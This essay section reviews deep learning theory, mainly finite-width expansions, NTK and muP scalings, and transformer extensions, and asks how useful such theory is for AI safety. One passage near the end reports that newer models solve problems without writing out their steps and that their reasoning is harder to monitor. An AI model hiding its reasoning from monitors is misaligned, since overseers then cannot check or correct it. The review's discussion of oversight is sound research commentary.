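Many theorists think of a practical network as an approximation of an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a smaller error. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size typically worsens performance but is worth accepting because it saves data, time, memory and computation. Refuting it would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

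PDLT shows only that finite width is better than infinite width under one particular scaling. In the book, feature learning depends on finite width, and a network can be too wide for its depth. But under the mean-field scaling, networks can learn features even at infinite width.

Even under that scaling, the two can be reconciled. If depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed L/n, feature learning survives, and one can regard a finite network as an approximation to the infinite network in this limit. The hypothesis is not yet precise enough to rule out this reading. Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem and ask what the limiting system looks like.

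### Experiments across widths

If networks approximate an infinite feature-learning network, sufficiently wide ones should all behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training the same architectures at a range of widths under μP. They compared losses, predictions on individual test items, and internal quantities such as attention matrices, which show how strongly a transformer connects each word to the others.

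The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task. For residual networks on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, 128 channels were enough for agreement throughout a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder image task, networks with about 512 channels stayed close to the widest ones for four passes. Four-layer transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. People use all of these widths in practice.

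One of the internal measurements bears directly on PDLT. In the image networks, the preactivations in the final block were Gaussian at the start and clearly non-Gaussian after training, and the trained distributions were nearly the same at every large width. In the book, departures from a Gaussian shrink as 1/n. A departure that stays the same as n grows is not a finite-width effect at all, so the book's expansion cannot produce it. (In the transformers the distributions stayed fairly Gaussian, though their parameters changed.)

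Vyas and colleagues also compared the two scalings on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer convolutional network set up so that the two versions coincided at width 128. Wider networks trained more slowly and performed worse under the NTK scaling, but trained slightly faster under μP. Roberts and Yaida would expect the NTK result, since in their theory greater width at fixed depth means less feature learning. But in practice, developers widen models because it improves them.

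The evidence for the mean-field side is weaker late in training. Networks of different widths behaved less alike as training went on, and this happened sooner on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues fitted the final loss to C n^(−β) + D, where n is the width. An expansion around the mean-field limit predicts β = 1 for every task. The fits were excellent, but the measured exponents varied between tasks and were far from 1. So a first-order correction fails here even when it starts from the better limit.

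Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the random variation between them, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. So that variation was not the main reason narrow networks did worse, though the book's emphasis on fluctuations might suggest it was. The one exception was on a small dataset with half its labels wrong, which the networks saw many times. There, some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. This is a counterexample to "wider is better", but one noisy dataset doesn't show the general benefit of being narrow that would refute the Discretization Hypothesis.

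All these comparisons hold the training time fixed. Developers usually increase data along with model size, and Vyas and colleagues make no claim about what happens then.

### Yaida's answer

One of the book's authors had already brought the two limits into a single framework. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, applies the book's methods to a family of scalings with one adjustable number s, between 0 and 1. The hidden layers start as before. The variance of the last layer's weights becomes C_W/n^(1+s), and the learning rate grows as n^s. Setting s = 0 gives the NTK scaling, and s = 1 gives μP. (Yang pointed out afterwards that the same family was in an appendix of the 2021 paper.)

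The leading amount of feature learning then depends on

γ = L/n^(1−s).

At s = 0 this is the familiar aspect ratio. At s = 1 the width drops out, so features keep evolving however wide the network is. For any s below 1, designers can preserve feature learning by increasing the depth in proportion to n^(1−s). Yaida concluded that μP is one of many scalings under which very large networks learn features, and that neither theory nor experiment had yet shown which was best.

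This is a good answer to the objection that the book's methods apply only to lazy networks, but a weaker answer to Vaintrob. The perturbative calculation works when γ is small. Yaida says the series can't be truncated at s = 1, because infinitely many quantities influence one another. That limit needs different methods. Between the extremes, the calculation works if γ is small, but feature learning is then again a modest correction to a network that learns no features.

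Researchers have continued to study finite networks from both starting points. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hanin (the book's collaborator) and Jiang on networks whose depth and width grow in proportion. They also cite corrections to the mean-field limit by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) and newer work on finite-size effects by Glasgow and colleagues (2025).

### What GPT-3's shape implies

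GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its L/n was about 0.008. We need several assumptions to conclude from this ratio that the book's theory applies well to GPT-3 and that the model learned features only weakly.

The most important assumption is that s = 0. With the same depth and width, γ is 0.008 at s = 0, about 0.87 at s = 0.5, and 96 at s = 1. But s describes how settings change with width, so a single model doesn't have a definite value of s. Whether a single model is lazy or feature-learning depends on the actual size of its initial weights, output and learning rates. The 200-neuron network from the beginning of this section has L/n = 0.01, close to GPT-3's, and changing only its output multiplier switched it between lazy and feature-learning.

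The inference also assumes that the coefficient of L/n stays moderate throughout training. A correction "of order L/n" could be 0.008 or 0.8, depending on the data and the length of training. The drift between widths in the experiments above gives no reason to expect a small coefficient after a long run on a hard task.

Then there are the assumptions about the network and its training, and several of these fail for transformers:

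- The formula is for an MLP, in which one number n describes the width. A transformer has several widths. In attention layers the Gaussian limit comes from increasing the number of attention heads, and GPT-3 had 96 of those per layer, which would make the ratio 1 instead of 0.008.
- Depth is just as ambiguous. Each of the 96 layers contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, but residual connections lower the effective depth.
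- Language models train on cross-entropy, not the squared error of the book's closed solution, and replace plain gradient descent with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each parameter separately.

Some of these failures make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so multiplying it by a single factor can't correct it. The conclusion is also hard to believe because language models have many neurons whose roles we can name. The small ratio is better evidence that the assumptions fail than that GPT-3 barely learned features.

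### Fine-tuning

The lazy picture may apply better after pretraining. Much alignment training is fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence from Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear in the parameters. If so, developers could use the NTK at the pretrained weights to predict how a training step on one example changes the model's answer to another. For example, they could check in advance whether teaching a model to refuse a dangerous request would also make it refuse a harmless one.

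PDLT cannot calculate that kernel. Its formulas average over random Gaussian weights, whereas pretrained weights result from the feature learning that the book treats as small. Researchers would have to measure the kernel on the model itself. They could still use the book's algebra around the pretrained weights, including the differential of the NTK (dNTK), which estimates how quickly the linear approximation goes wrong. But the guarantee that later terms are smaller by further powers of L/n depends on random initialization and would not carry over. Some fine-tuning runs are nearly linear, but long reinforcement learning runs may not be, since they can change a model's behaviour much more. Developers could check a particular run by comparing the kernel before and after.

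## How far the theory is from frontier models and from the questions safety asks

Even if the book's infinite-width limit were the right starting point, PDLT would describe simpler systems than the ones safety researchers worry about, and it would answer a different kind of question from the ones they ask. Sceptics add that deep learning theory in general has produced few practical results. Defenders have replies to each objection, but most of the successes they cite come from work other than PDLT.

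### From MLPs to transformers

Frontier language models are transformers with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Developers first train them on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with an adaptive optimizer, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PDLT's formula for a trained network contains the inverse of H(X, X), a matrix with a row and a column for each training example. The matrix has a trillion entries for a million examples and would have 10²⁴ for a trillion tokens. Theorists can often avoid the full matrix by working with statistics of the data. Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle because the formula assumes a fixed list of inputs and correct outputs, whereas the training examples in reinforcement learning come from the model itself and change as it learns.

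The most direct attempt to close this gap is a 2023 paper by Dinan, Zhang and Yaida, who also co-wrote the book. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* follows a signal through each part of a randomly initialized transformer and requires that it neither grow nor shrink as the width n increases. In an attention layer, for example, each of several parallel "heads" computes how strongly one word should draw on another by multiplying two lists of C numbers term by term and adding the products. With random weights, this sum has a typical size of √C, which justifies the usual practice of dividing it by √C.

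They then require each parameter group's contribution to the NTK to stay the same size as the network gets wider. A neuron has n incoming weights but only one bias, so at equal learning rates the weights would contribute about n times as much. The weights therefore need a learning rate n times smaller than the bias does. For AdamW, a common adaptive optimizer, both rates shrink by a further factor of √n, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

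Dinan and colleagues tested these settings against standard ones on three models.

| Model | Parameters | Task | What they tuned | Effect of the new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 86 million | Classifying ImageNet photographs | Learning rate and weight decay | Higher accuracy, fewer sudden spikes in training |
| BART-large | 405 million | Restoring corrupted text | Learning rate | Marginally worse, but less sensitive to a low learning rate |
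| R2C2 | 2.7 billion | Restoring corrupted text | Nothing | Faster progress over the first 15,000 steps, where the runs stopped |

The image result is the most solid because they tuned both versions and repeated each run with three random seeds. They traced the gain to the positional embeddings, trainable numbers that tell the network where each patch of an image belongs. These act like biases, and the theory had raised their learning rate relative to the other weights by a factor of 768, the model's width. For most of the other weights, the best learning rate was nearly the same with or without the theory. The theory therefore led to a neglected setting that matters, which is useful to an engineer but explains very little about what the network learns.

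They also tried μP on the image model, and a hybrid halfway between μP and the NTK scaling. The hybrid did best and μP did worst. This is weak evidence against μP, because μP is meant to carry settings from one width to another and all the image models had the same width. At a single width, a scaling rule only sets the initial weight sizes and relative learning rates.

Dinan and colleagues left out the finite-width correction, explaining in a footnote that it would quadruple the length of their paper and wasn't needed to find the scalings. They also skipped the search for critical settings, because normalization layers and residual connections already prevent most exploding and vanishing signals. The paper therefore extends the book's leading-order methods to transformers, but leaves out the correction that accounts for feature learning.

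Greater width alone may not make the missing correction negligible. The attention scores of a random transformer are Gaussian up to corrections of order 1/C, where C is the size of each attention head. C was 64 in all three models, because the wider models had more heads of the same size. Adding heads of the same size does not bring a transformer's attention scores closer to the infinite-width limit.

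### Trained transformers

Later papers have supplied some of the missing pieces. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) builds on the book and gives rules for computing the statistics of the NTK at finite width, using diagrams that physicists use to organize long sums. Any account of training needs these statistics, whereas preactivation statistics describe only the random start. *Collective Kernel EFT for Pre-activation ResNets* (2026) works out finite-width corrections for residual networks, but only at initialization. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) treats training as a deformation of the effective theory but leaves the mathematical form of that deformation open. It also warns that modern architectures may contain structures that a simple finite-width expansion misses.

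Theorists who start from other limits have made more progress on training. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) and *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) both study transformers during training, the second in the mean-field setting. To keep a very deep residual network stable, these theorists can multiply each layer's contribution by either 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the depth. According to Simon and colleagues, who cite *Don't be lazy* (2025), the two choices lead realistic transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

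*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the NTK stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough. The proof covers transformer decoders, the type of network used in most language models. This strengthens the case for treating fine-tuning as nearly linear, but researchers would still have to measure the kernel on the pretrained model.

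Nobody seems to have developed a finite-width theory of a transformer trained from scratch that includes the book's corrections. Commenting on LessWrong as danroberts, Roberts called a post and its analysis "some evidence that it might perhaps be tractable" to apply the book's tools directly to transformers and language models. The existing transformer calculation supports a similarly modest conclusion.

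### From averages to a single model

Even with a better theory of transformers, we might not be able to answer the questions that matter for safety. Simon and colleagues hope for a field, which they call learning mechanics, that favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. PDLT fits this description, and its averages over random initializations give no guarantee about a single deployed model.

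PDLT still provides some information about that model, because it gives the spread of the trained functions as well as their average. If the spread is small, nearly every trained network behaves like the typical one. Rare cases are harder to predict. Suppose a dangerous output lies ten standard deviations from the mean. The mean and variance alone guarantee only that at most one random draw in a hundred produces it. If the distribution were exactly Gaussian, the figure would be less than one in 10²². The true figure depends on high-order correlations, which are the first quantities that a short expansion in 1/n gets wrong, as the six-point correlation of the deep linear network showed.

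Even a correct figure would apply to random draws of the initial weights for a fixed input. A trained model has fixed weights and receives many different inputs, including some that users will design to make it fail.

Lawrence Chan made this point in April 2026 in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues. Chan thought they had argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. Chan wrote that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. By that measure, it is less ambitious than even moderate versions of the programme to reverse-engineer models.

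A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan partly retracted the review. Chan had thought of μP as one person's work, but had since learned that it grew out of earlier research on how signals travel through random networks. Chan now saw that research, together with the mean-field theory of training, as a tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. Chan agreed with a commenter that PDLT is similar in spirit, and suggested it might continue the work on signals. But the retraction covered only whether the field makes progress. Chan still considered a theory of which particular features a network learns "far from established", and did not withdraw the point about auditing.

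Simon and colleagues have some evidence that separately trained networks converge, in which case we could learn a good deal about each network from a theory of the typical one. Image generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models also become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. However, the researchers add that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Even models that agree on almost every input can also differ on the rare ones that matter for safety.

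Simon and colleagues' main reply is that people can study deep learning at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals the psychology. On this view, learning mechanics is the wrong level for auditing a model, but it would help indirectly. For example, interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. A mathematical theory could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how a network's mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that theory could identify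 the quantities worth describing.

The analogy shows how low-level theory can be useful even though it does not do the auditing. On this view, the theory's value for safety depends on whether interpretability researchers adopt its results, and so far they have taken little from PDLT beyond the proposals for effective features and renormalization.

### A theory of data

One commenter on Chan's review found deep learning theory impressive, and argued that if such sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about frontier language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work shows how much of the brain's complexity must come from their organization. Theory also can't yet account for some obvious similarities between tasks. Writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code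 than like designing a jet turbine, but no one knows a principled way to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

PDLT can be criticised for leaving out much of what makes images learnable. The training data enter its formulas as given numbers, and nothing in the theory distinguishes photographs or prose from arbitrary data. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same way would not change the performance the formulas predict. This is correct for an MLP, because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours.

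Chan was unconvinced, because a well-known 2016 result had already implied that any theory of generalization must refer to the structure of the task, the data or both. It showed that networks can fit completely random labels, from which nothing generalizes. Chan also doubted that a theory of data would be more useful than the theories it was meant to replace, and pointed out that generalization depends on the learner too, since not everything can learn from data.

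Simon and colleagues say that the field needs both theories, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. That seems right, though the theory of data, which the commenter pointed to, is more pressing for safety because a model's dangerous behavior depends on its training data.

### The record of predictions

Hoogland (2023) was much harsher in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, writing that most results in the field "are not actually deep, about learning, or even theories". Much of the criticism concerned classical learning theory, in which researchers try to prove upper limits on a network's error. Hoogland considered these limits too loose to be at all informative about systems of interest. But Hoogland also criticized the NTK, and had used PDLT, among other books, to prepare the series of posts that this one introduced.

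The most popular reply came from Ege Erdil, who was still waiting for "concrete out-of-sample predictions" from any theory of deep learning. Erdil wrote that theorists had so far mostly explained what people had already observed, which is easy to do informally.

PDLT does rather badly by this standard. Its results on the ReLU explained what practitioners already did. The book does predict a best ratio of depth to width, but it reports no test of that prediction. The transformer paper comes closer, since Dinan and colleagues derived their settings and then tested them. But the theory predicted that signals and updates would keep a reasonable size, not how much accuracy would improve, so a worse result for BART-large couldn't count against it.

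The infinite-width theory has done better for networks in the lazy regime, where theorists can accurately predict a network's average error on new examples given the statistics of its data. Erdil asked for this kind of quantitative prediction, though it comes from work on kernels outside the book. The theory fails for networks that learn features, which often need far less data than it predicts.

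Simon and colleagues expect a full theory of language models to take a long time, and argue that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning are already useful. These are their examples, with the book's share in each:

- Hyperparameter scaling is the strongest case. The widely used method, μP, came from Yang and Hu, whose work does not depend on PDLT. The book did lead to Yaida's family of scalings and to the transformer settings above. Chan reported that engineers had not found the academic theories useful for language models, and that one can derive μP from a simple toy model.
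- Data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced a given output. Some methods use the NTK, which dates from 2018, and measure it on the trained model itself. They do not need the book's corrections.
- Empirical scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation. Researchers found them by measurement, and no theory yet predicts their exponents reliably in realistic settings.
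- Some newer optimizers also have theoretical motivations, but these do not come from PDLT.

Simon and colleagues mention the book in a footnote, as one of six works on finite-size corrections. This fairly reflects its small role in practical work so far.

Of these results, data attribution has the clearest use in safety, because investigators could use it to trace a model's bad behaviour to particular training examples. It also partly answers Chan's objection, since it applies to one specific network. Hyperparameter scaling mainly makes large models cheaper to train. When a commenter said that μP did not seem likely to lead to safety-relevant understanding, Chan agreed, and said it mattered only as evidence that theory can have practical successes. Hoogland had also warned that a good theory could speed up AI capabilities, and thought it fortunate that learning theory showed no sign of being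 useful yet. The successes since then have done little to remove that worry.

### Singular learning theory

Hoogland's preferred alternative was singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, which violates a basic assumption of classical statistics. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains that SLT drops this assumption and measures how much freedom the weights have around a particular solution. He also explains that learning trades accuracy against this measure of complexity. Hoogland liked SLT because it deals with the structure of individual models, which PDLT's averages do not.

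The usual objection to SLT is that it describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Murfet grants that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification yet. Another reader of Hoogland's post, interstice, said that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that SLT had so far done this less well than the NTK.

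### How much time theory has

Safety teams at the leading companies have been moving away from research that would take a long time to become useful. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later Lindsey set Anthropic's time horizon at 18 months or less. The shift is partly because of how the newest models reason. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

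PDLT does not fit this schedule, because at its current pace it will contribute nothing within 18 months. The manuscript appeared in 2021 and the transformer paper in 2023, and more than three years later the finite-width theory still doesn't cover a trained transformer.

Progress could speed up, because AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. The calculation that Dinan and colleagues skipped once seemed too much work for a footnote, but these systems might now do it in days. It looks well suited to them because it is long and mostly mechanical, the method exists, and anyone can check the answer by generating random transformers and measuring them.

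The result would still describe transformers before training. To go further, theorists would have to work out how to include natural data in the theory and what to use in place of the expansion once features have moved far from their random initialization. AI may help with these problems too, but they are less well defined, and progress on them will require experiments as well as proofs.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, and argue that people cannot oversee AI systems without a theory they can read. Chan found this the weakest of their replies, largely because of doubts about how useful the present work is. AI also speeds up the development of new models, so even if theory progressed much faster, it could still arrive after the systems it was meant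 to describe.
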